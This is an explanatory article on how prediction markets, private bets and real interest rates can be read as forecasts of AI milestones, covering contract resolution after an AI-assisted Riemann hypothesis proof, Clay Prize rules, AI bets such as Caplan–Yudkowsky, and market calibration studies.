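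A checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so someone also has to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement, and that two separate tools matched it to the theorem Alpöge proved. The communities certified both parts on 21 November, so "the date of the check" could mean either of two days.

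Acceptance is harder to date, because mathematicians can be sure that a proof is correct without understanding it. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important proof usually takes months after its announcement. In this case the checking came first, and the understanding has barely begun. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright, but this gap is in the explanation, because the Lean proof is complete.

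James Maynard, a Fields medallist, told the BBC that it was a little disappointing that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026). A contract that requires "general acceptance" could probably pay now if the term means agreement that the hypothesis is true, but payment could take years if it means that experts understand the argument.

### The Clay Institute's prize

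The Millennium Prize will take longest. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires the solution to be published in a refereed journal of worldwide repute or another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute next decides whether to examine it in detail, and if so appoints a committee of at least three people. The institute can still decide to award nothing.

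If a suitable journal published the Riemann proof this month, the earliest possible award would be in December 2028. The only Millennium Prize awarded so far took longer. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in 2010.

Because of the two-year wait, the next Millennium Prize could be awarded before 2028 only if a solution was published by the end of 2025, unless the institute changed or waived its rules. No such paper was known in June 2026, and the institute describes a plausible solution in its rules as "effectively unmissable". Solflare still listed Kalshi's contract on an award before 2028 at 13% that month. The price may have been out of date, or buyers may have been betting on when someone would solve a problem without checking when the institute could pay.

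The wait may also explain why the implied hazard jumped in 2028, the first year in which a solution published in 2026 could win. An award has to come at least two years after publication, so the ladder's median of October 2032 for an award corresponds to a median of October 2030 or earlier for publication of a solution.

It is unclear whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will pay for a proof found with AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in early December that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and added, "We haven't decided" (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It also says that the principles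 behind the rules remain valid and that "the unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable".

That makes a special exception for Riemann look unlikely, though the statement does not rule one out. The existing rules allow the institute to withhold a prize if it cannot decide who deserves credit. It can reconsider if new information appears, but only after another two years.

Kalshi's contract could also resolve to No even if the institute pays, because the rules require a "positive proof as originally stated" and exclude disproofs. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and the institute accepts an answer in either direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's result as a "blowup", a case without a smooth solution. A buyer of Yes could argue that the institute's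 official description lists a blowup as one of the statements to prove, while a buyer of No could call the same result a counterexample.

### One proof, five contracts

Contracts on AI and the Millennium problems resolve differently on the same news:

| Contract | Deciding condition | Effect of the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: OpenAI finds the first proof of Riemann before 2027 | Date of public release | Points to No, because the proof came from Anthropic |
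| Manifold: human or AI solves Riemann by 2028 | Peer review and a prestigious journal | Waits for a journal |
| Manifold: AI solves a Millennium problem before 2032 | Journal, general acceptance, and AI as the principal solver | Waits for a journal and a decision on credit |
| Manifold: AI solves a Millennium problem | No human contribution to the solution | Depends on what Alpöge contributed |
| Kalshi: next Millennium Prize | Official award by the Clay Institute | No award before December 2028 under current rules |

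The rules of Manifold's OpenAI contract allow an extension if an OpenAI proof's validity is still uncertain at the deadline. Manifold's contract on who solves the Riemann hypothesis also requires recognition by leading experts, and a journal editor may not know how to handle 17 million lines of code.

Credit for a proof could be just as contentious. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires AI to be more than a tool for human mathematicians. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate him, while Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge–Claude proof". Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* has a stricter rule that excludes any human help with the solution, so even a short hint from Alpöge might resolve it to No.

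### Who decides a dispute

On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, and anyone can challenge the proposal by putting up a bond of their own. If a second proposal is also challenged, the outcome is decided by a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, who may own the contracts they are judging. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a case still open on 6 December, in which traders had challenged two proposed Yes outcomes. The contract concerns activity in wallets that the data firm Arkham attributes to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, so its payout depends on Arkham's labels as well as on who owns the coins.

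Kalshi decides outcomes itself, using the contract's rules and the sources named in them. The Millennium Prize contract lists 23 sources, including the Clay Institute, *Nature* and Fox News, and their employees may not trade it. Metaculus staff decide the outcomes of questions on that site. They can annul a question if its wording no longer allows a clear answer, in which case nobody gains or loses points.

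The person who creates a Manifold question normally resolves it. Moderators can step in if that person doesn't, and the company manages some questions itself. This arrangement caused a problem in 2025, when the user who created the yearly AGI questions deleted their account. On "Will we get AGI before 2026?", 316 traders had traded 230,000 units of play money, and the price was 5%. Another 22 open questions, with deadlines up to 2048, used the same loose definition.

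A moderator proposed making the questions follow Manifold's adversarial Turing test. Some traders objected that the original wording required a system to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", which a chat would not test. Others wanted to annul all the questions and start again. The moderator admitted betting heavily on No and favouring strict criteria, and one participant asked for moderators with no stake in the outcome.

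Around the start of the argument, one purchase of No for 4,000 units pushed the price from 10% to 5%, and another for 1,250 units pushed it from 9% to 5%. The buyers may have changed their minds about AI or expected stricter rules, and the price alone does not show which.

The possibility of annulment affects prices differently on different sites. On Manifold, annulment returns everyone's stake. If a contract costs *P*, has a chance *c* of annulment and otherwise pays with probability *q*, a buyer breaks even when

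P = c × P + (1 − c) × q

which simplifies to P = q. The price is then the probability of Yes if the question survives, however likely annulment is. The refund also takes back profits from earlier sales, and one trader complained that this could happen years after the trade.

Polymarket can instead settle an undecidable question at 50 cents for each side. The break-even price is then

P = (1 − c) × q + 0.5 × c

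When an event is unlikely, the chance that nobody can agree on what happened can add more to a contract's price than the chance of Yes. If a contract on an early AI date has a 5% chance of ending in such a disagreement and paying 50 cents, and otherwise a 2% chance of paying $1 for Yes, it is worth 4.4 cents. The possible disagreement accounts for 2.5 of those cents.

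## Inferring probabilities from private bets and from interest rates

The two people in a private bet write their own rules, pick their own judges and agree on terms that nobody else has to accept. The stakes depend on the beliefs of only two people and are not enough to determine either person's probability estimate.

### What two stakes reveal

Suppose Ann bets Ben that a robot will pass the kitchen test by the end of 2029. Ann stakes *Y* dollars on Yes, Ben stakes *N* dollars on No, and the winner takes both stakes. Ann's bet is at odds of *N* to *Y* against, and both expect to break even if the probability of Yes is *Y*/(*Y* + *N*). If Ann stakes $30 and Ben stakes $70, the break-even probability is 30%. Ann thinks the probability is 40%, so she expects to gain 0.40 × $70 − 0.60 × $30 = $10. Ben thinks it is 25%, so he expects to gain 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5.

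Ann and Ben could have agreed on any break-even probability between 25% and 40%. Someone who knows only the stakes can conclude that Ann's probability is at least 30% and Ben's is at most 30%. Two people who believed 99% and 1% could have accepted the same stakes, so the 30% is not a compromise forecast. A refused bet can provide another bound. If Ann refuses to stake $45 against $55, her probability is probably below 45%, although she may just not want to risk any more money.

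All of this assumes that the bettors care only about the stakes. Suppose Ann writes a robotics newsletter and values the attention from a public bet at $30, whoever wins. She would take the bet even if she thought a pass was impossible. If Ben valued the attention equally, he would accept at any probability up to 60%. With stakes of $3,000 and $7,000, the same $30 would leave the bounds within half a percentage point of 30%.

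Pride moves the break-even probability towards 50%. If being proved right is worth $500 to Ann and being proved wrong costs her $500, her break-even probability for the $30 bet is (30 + 500)/(100 + 1,000), or 48%.

### Four bets on AI

In one of the oldest public bets on AI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes totaled $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*, Long Bets). If each man put up half, the break-even probability is 50%, so Kurzweil's probability was at least 50% and Kapor's at most 50%.

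Neither bettor can keep the winnings, which go to the Kurzweil Foundation or to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The bet was also partly meant to attract publicity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes it as the intended first bet in the Long Now Foundation's programme of long-term wagers. The 50% is therefore a loose bound. It also describes what the two believed in 2002, because the terms of a bet, unlike a market price, do not change with the news.

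The rules also make this test harder than most, so a system that fools people in brief chats has not won Kurzweil the bet. According to the terms quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each of three judges chats by text with the computer and three humans for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records probabilities of 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Because they stated these probabilities openly, their bet shows how much information a reader would lose by seeing only the stakes.

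Christiano proposed scoring the bet in "epistemic credit", measured in bits, and neither he nor Yudkowsky staked money. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he had given it a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. No gold would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. If these amounts were stakes, an eighth against one, the break-even probability would be 11%. An observer who saw only those stakes would know that Yudkowsky's probability was above 11% and Christiano's was below it, but not that one was twice the other.

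The two had also answered slightly different questions. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before that summer's contest. In a clarification quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that both the bet and a Manifold market on it use the stricter version.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached gold level on the 2025 problems in July of that year. The model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The market resolved to Yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

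Christiano had written beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Readers can use a statement like this when the result comes in, whereas from a bet alone they learn only who won. Christiano was more cautious about how the result should affect the two forecasters' reputations, since neither had thought about the question for long.

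The bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, has far more lopsided stakes. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 91%.

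Brundage's probability should therefore be at least 91%, while Marcus's could be anything up to 91%. The post warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which makes sense because an upper bound of 91% rules out very little.

Even the bound on Brundage is loose. He and Marcus each promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the outcome decides only who picks the charity. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would do 90% as much good as his own choice. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000 instead of $20,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $200. If being right in public is worth another $1,000 to him and being wrong costs him another $1,000, his break-even probability falls from 91% to 3,000/4,200, or 71%.

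Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 17% chance of Brundage winning among 54 forecasters in January 2025, far below 91%. Anyone who believed that figure would have expected to gain more than $16,000 for their charity by taking Marcus's side. The list of tasks explains some of the forecasters' doubt. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and AI must do at least one of these for Brundage to win, even if it can do the other seven. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

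The judges have broad discretion, which they may need if they are asked to decide whether the Riemann proof is a "paradigm-shifting" discovery made with little or no human involvement.

A 2025 bet concerned AI companies' revenue rather than AI's abilities. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) report that Remmelt, who expected a crash by the end of 2026, staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000. They give the implied probability as 5/30, or 16.67%. The stakes were large enough for the odds to indicate what each bettor believed. Remmelt probably gave a crash at least a 17% chance, and Abramovitch no more than that.

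They defined a crash narrowly, however, as any two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Share prices could have halved without triggering any of them. By February 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year, according to comments on Remmelt's copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, where Abramovitch reported having asked for payment.

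### When the event changes what money is worth

Winning $1,000 on a bet that AI will transform the economy may be a disappointment if everyone is rich by then, or a rescue if the winner has just lost a job. Let *k* be the value of a dollar after the event, relative to a dollar if the event does not happen. A buyer pays *p* for a contract and believes that the event has probability *q*. If it happens, the buyer gains 1 − p dollars, each worth *k*. If not, the buyer loses *p* dollars. The buyer breaks even when

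q × k × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p

and dividing both sides by (1 − q)(1 − p) gives

p/(1 − p) = k × q/(1 − q)

The market odds equal the believed odds times *k*. For example, a belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1:1, so if *k* is one half, the market odds are 1:2 and the price is 33 cents.

| Believed probability | Price if k = 0.1 | Price if k = 0.5 | Price if k = 1 | Price if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
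| 10% | 1 cent | 5 cents | 10 cents | 18 cents |
| 50% | 9 cents | 33 cents | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| 80% | 29 cents | 67 cents | 80 cents | 89 cents |

Dividing the market odds by *k* gives the odds that traders believe. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2029 cost 44 cents in April, which implies a believed probability of 61% if *k* is one half and 28% if *k* is 2. An announcement alone might barely change the value of a dollar, so *k* may be close to 1 for that contract, but it could be far from 1 for a contract on the automation of most jobs.

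People differ in their *k* as well as in their beliefs. The cook who would pay 35 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying out, to hedge against losing work to robots, has a *k* of about 1.3. A shareholder in the robot company probably has a *k* below 1. Even if both thought the event had a 50% chance, the cook would want to buy the contract from the shareholder.

The economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. One way he can win is if inflation-adjusted world output reaches at least four times a benchmark level. If his own wealth also quadrupled and he had logarithmic utility, a dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to him, so even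 a 50% belief in that outcome would justify paying only 20 cents per dollar of payout.

At the extreme, *k* is zero and a payout has no value. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that this could happen under two opposite outcomes, human extinction or an economy so rich that everyone can consume as much as they like. A contract that paid only in those cases would be worthless however likely traders thought they were, short of certainty, so nobody could infer traders' expectations from its price.

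### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* describes a way around this that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The person who expects the world to end gets the money today and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

Caplan and Yudkowsky used this arrangement in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Under the rules, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

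Caplan gave up the use of the $100 for 13 years. With a real interest rate of *r* (the rate after subtracting inflation), the money would otherwise have grown to $100 × (1 + r)^13. If *q* is the probability that the world ends, Caplan breaks even when

(1 − q) × $200 = $100 × (1 + r)^13

so q = 1 − (1 + r)^13/2.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second wager with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, to come back as $500 after inflation in just under four years. Treating that wait as four years gives these break-even probabilities:

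| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colburn, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

At 2% interest, Caplan's probability of doom by 2030 in the first bet should be below 35%, and Yudkowsky's above it. Reading the bet as 50% ignores the interest. The lower bound on Yudkowsky's probability depends on the interest rate he would pay to borrow elsewhere. Someone whose bank charges 6% above inflation would accept Caplan's $100 even if they believed the world was perfectly safe. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

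Yudkowsky's own account of the bet weakens the inference further. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, so he decided to use Caplan's record to help the world survive. He said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

The upper bound on Caplan's probability is more reliable, and accounting for other risks lowers it. If there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs will not pay, the bound falls from 35% to 28%. It also covers every way the world could end, not just AI, since Caplan could not collect after a nuclear war either.

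Colburn's acceptance is more informative, because doubling in four years means paying 19% a year above inflation. Few people would borrow at that rate if they felt sure they would have to repay. But Colburn can lose at most $250 plus interest, which some people would happily pay to take part in a public argument.

### From one loan to the bond market

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. If many people did borrow for that reason, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based a forecasting method on this effect in January 2023.

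The method starts from a person who is deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year. Suppose that the person's consumption grows at a rate *g*, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and that the person has a probability *d* of dying before the year is over. With ρ standing for impatience, saving is just worthwhile when

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)/(1 − d)

With 1% impatience, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. With 30% growth it is 31%, because people who expect to be much richer next year want to save less and borrow more. With 2% growth and a 10% risk of extinction, the rate is 14%, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

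Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define two scenarios: aligned AI that lifts world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI that causes extinction. The prospect of either raises real interest rates, so they prefer rates to share prices, which fast growth may raise but extinction would lower.

Investors are not certain of either scenario, so the rate has to reflect a probability. If a bond pays in *h* years and a probability π exists that the payment will be worthless by then, the bond loses that fraction of its value. With r₀ as the rate that would apply without the risk,

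π = 1 − ((1 + r₀)/(1 + r))^h

This is the formula for Caplan's bet with the bond's growth in place of the doubling. If r₀ is 2%, the real interest rates look like this:

| Probability that the payment becomes worthless | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

Explosive economic growth has nearly the same effect as extinction. If growth ran at 30% instead of 2% for the last ten years before payment, a dollar would be worth about an eleventh as much.

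### The evidence and the inference

The method works only if growth expectations affect real rates. Earlier studies mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a guess at future inflation from ordinary bond yields, and often found little or no link with growth. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields on these bonds tended to be followed by higher growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years.

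They call that result only a correlation, and the periods overlap heavily. The American bond data start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so the 20-year comparison has only four starting years. Two other tests support the link. One uses professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries over 30 years, and the other uses bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

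Because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low in January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over that period or markets were badly wrong about it. Halperin still held the first view in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but Halperin considered it within historical norms. He called the method "a simple gut check" that can rule out confidence in 30% growth soon but would not easily distinguish 5% growth from 2%.

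The formula supports that modest reading but not a stronger one. If r₀ is 2%, a 50% chance would require a rate of 4.4%. A rate of 2.75% is far below that, but it still fits a chance of about 20%, which is too high to count as a forecast that nothing will happen. If r₀ were 1%, the same 2.75% would imply 40%, and if r₀ were 2.75%, it would imply zero. Because nobody observes r₀, interest rates provide a much rougher estimate than a contract price does.

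### Objections to the method

Expecting to be rich may not make a future dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new things to buy, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, people may want to save for them. Chow and colleagues consider models with new goods, as well as models in which households follow rules of thumb or don't look far ahead. They maintain that their basic argument still holds. Their reply is more convincing for a doubling of income than for a world with goods nobody has yet imagined.

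The gains may also go to people who do not set bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In models of this type, AI enriches shareholders, while the households that price safe bonds expect to consume less and so save more. But Maresca (2025) found strong upward pressure on rates in a different model, where households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. Whether rates rise or fall depends on assumptions about who owns what.

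Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with the Metaculus median date for general AI moving earlier. On the simple theory, good news about AI progress should have raised yields.

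The result may be due to chance. Compared with randomly chosen dates in the same years, and after a correction for testing many bonds, it is significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039) but not for 30 days (p = 0.13). Sorting the releases by a Metaculus median also adds noise, because a few dozen recent forecasters can move the median.

If the falls in yields are real, the simple theory's explanations for them are odd. One is that each release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, such as that AI may shift wealth towards people who save a lot, or may make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that yields alone cannot show what investors expect from it.

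Investors who expect extinction also have a weak incentive to correct the price. They could bet against 30-year bonds, but they would profit only if other people came to share their view while there was still time to spend the money. The second half of the 2023 conclusion, that markets may be wrong, is therefore easier to believe about extinction than about growth.

### Real interest rates up to December 2026

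Real rates have risen sharply since Halperin's interview. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 1.84% in November 2025 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025) and reached a low of 1.72% on 27 February 2026 (ConvexTrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026). It was 2.92% on 16 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026) and 2.95% in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The previous peak in Multpl's *10 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) was 2.89%, in November 2008 during the financial crisis.

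If the whole rise since February came from a new fear or hope that money would become worthless within ten years, the formula would give an added probability of 1 − (1.0172/1.0295)^10, or 11%. But the rise could also have several other causes. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates even if AI never proves transformative. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also reports that this investment pushes rates up, but found in August that weaker housing investment was offsetting it.

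A strategist quoted by Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, favours the explanation closest to that of Chow and colleagues, that investors expect a productivity boom. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. Long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November over possible restrictions on data centres. Brooks would have expected yields to fall too if AI were driving them. This is stronger evidence against the explanation based on borrowing for data centres than against the productivity one, because investors can doubt that data centres will get building permits this year and still expect a boom in the 2030s.

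The ten-year real yield rose by only 0.03 percentage points between 16 November and early December, a period that includes the announcement of the Riemann proof. By the same formula, that corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points of probability. The price of Kalshi's contract on an answer to P versus NP before 2028 rose tenfold within a week. Other news may have hidden a reaction in the bond market, or bond investors may have seen little connection between a proof about prime numbers and economic growth.

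## How often prices have matched outcomes, and how to adjust and combine them

Prices are well calibrated when the probabilities they imply match how often the events happen. For example, contracts that cost 20 cents should pay out about 20% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many contracts, because a single outcome is consistent with almost any price. A long record can justify adjusting today's prices, but the record for AI is short and mixed.

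### Measuring calibration

Suppose that an exchange has settled 460 contracts. An analyst notes each contract's price 30 days after trading began, sorts the contracts into groups by price and counts how many in each group paid:

| Price | Contracts | Average price | Contracts that paid | Share that paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cents | 200 | 10 cents | 12 | 6% | −4 points |
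| 20 to 39 cents | 100 | 30 cents | 24 | 24% | −6 points |
| 40 to 59 cents | 60 | 50 cents | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 60 to 79 cents | 50 | 70 cents | 38 | 76% | +6 points |
| 80 cents or more | 50 | 90 cents | 47 | 94% | +4 points |

Cheap contracts paid less often than their prices implied and expensive ones more often, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Luck could explain part of it. If every contract in the second group had a 30% chance of paying, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that 24 or fewer of the 100 paid. Luck plays a larger role when many contracts depend on the same event, since one election can decide fifty of them.

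A well-calibrated forecast can still fail to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In the data behind *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, 32% of settled AI questions on Manifold resolved to Yes, so someone who had answered "32%" to every one would have been perfectly calibrated.

### The correction formula

Analysts usually describe miscalibration with a straight line in log-odds. If *p* is the price and *q* is the corrected probability, then

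ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The constant *a* and the slope *b* are the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The formula is equivalent to raising the market odds to the power *b* and multiplying the result by e^a.

When the constant is zero, a slope above 1 corrects prices that have been too close to 50% by moving probabilities further from it, and a slope below 1 corrects prices that have been too extreme by moving probabilities towards 50%. A slope of 1.3 fits the invented exchange well, giving 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% for the five groups.

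The constant shifts all the probabilities in one direction. A constant of −0.4 multiplies all odds by 0.67, so 50% becomes 40% and 20% becomes 14%. A negative constant is appropriate when events at every price level have happened less often than the prices implied.

A contract on an AI milestone priced at 20 cents has market odds of 0.25. With a slope of 1.3, the adjusted odds are 0.25^1.3 = 0.165, and the adjusted probability is 0.165/1.165, or 14%. A slope of 1.7 gives 9%, and a slope of 0.7 gives 27%. Because the result depends so much on the slope, the slope has to come from records of past prices and outcomes.

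### How the slope varies on Kalshi and Polymarket

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the formula to 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025, leaving out prices below 5 cents or above 95. For Kalshi, Le divided the trades by subject, time to closing and size. The average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 for trades made more than a month before closing, so prices were more timid when the outcome was far off. The last column below applies each long-range slope to a 20-cent contract, with a constant of zero:

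| Subject | Slope in the last hour | Slope more than a month ahead | 20 cents more than a month ahead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.96 | 21% |

On both Polymarket and Kalshi, political prices were too close to 50% at almost every point before closing. A 70-cent political contract a week before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%. The pattern also held when Le fitted a rising curve to the outcomes instead of using the formula. By that curve, 75-cent political contracts on Kalshi paid out about 89% of the time, compared with 69% for 75-cent weather contracts. Le suggests that traders with strong convictions on both sides may hold political prices near the middle, but the data cannot establish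 the cause.

Prices in political trades on Kalshi were too close to 50%, more so in large trades than in small ones. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. One would expect the opposite if big traders knew more, and Le could not confirm the pattern on Polymarket.

These slopes are less precise than they look. After allowing for trades that depend on the same event, Le attributes roughly half of the variation between groups to noise. Slopes also vary within a subject, which its average doesn't show. They ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, but from 0.54 to 1.64 for those on the Trump administration.

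### Large errors in the middle, small ones at the ends

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studies 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. It sorts purchases into price bins, mostly five cents wide, and weights each contract equally within a bin. In the bin starting at 35 cents, contracts paid 5.86 percentage points less often than their prices implied. In the bin starting at 60 cents, they paid 7.28 points more often.

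If each bin's average price is its midpoint, those two errors correspond to a slope of about 1.6, which agrees with Le's finding that prices tend to be too close to 50%. But that slope would turn a price of 7 cents into a probability of 1.6%, implying an error of more than five points, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no error larger than 0.53 points below 10 cents. A single slope therefore cannot fit both the middle and the ends of their data.

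This matters for contracts on early AI dates, which often cost less than 10 cents. Le's political slope would convert a 5-cent price to a probability of 0.6%, whereas adjusting for the Polymarket errors would give between about 4.5% and 5.5%. The two results may be compatible, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combined purchases regardless of how long before settlement they were made, and the bias may be larger for distant events. But Le's slopes come from prices of 5 cents or more, so applying them to a 2-cent contract is a guess.

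Whether cheap contracts were bad purchases at all depends on how they are counted:

| What gets equal weight | Average return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Each contract | −6.3% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped together | +4.1% |

The first figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from −47% to +8%. Returns were lower for events with many contracts and for events on which people spent a lot. The same issue would arise with AI milestones, where an exchange may list ten deadlines for one event. If the milestone never arrives, an analyst can count this as ten overpriced contracts or as one.

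The losses per dollar also look larger than the errors in probability. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents cost 1.17 cents on average and paid out about 0.94% of the time. The 0.23-point difference is about a fifth of the price, but few readers of a forecast would notice an error that small.

### The last minutes, and combined bets

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices matched outcomes closely from four hours to half an hour before a game ended. In the last ten minutes, calibration slopes rose to between 1.6 and 4.6, and hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out.

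Moshrefi prefers the explanation that people with losing positions pay extra to escape them. Hindsight may explain part of the result, because Moshrefi counted back from the actual end of each game, which spectators could not know in advance. A hockey team that equalises late sends the game into overtime, so the minutes before its goal no longer fall within the last ten. The final minutes therefore include few comebacks, which alone would make the trailing team look overpriced.

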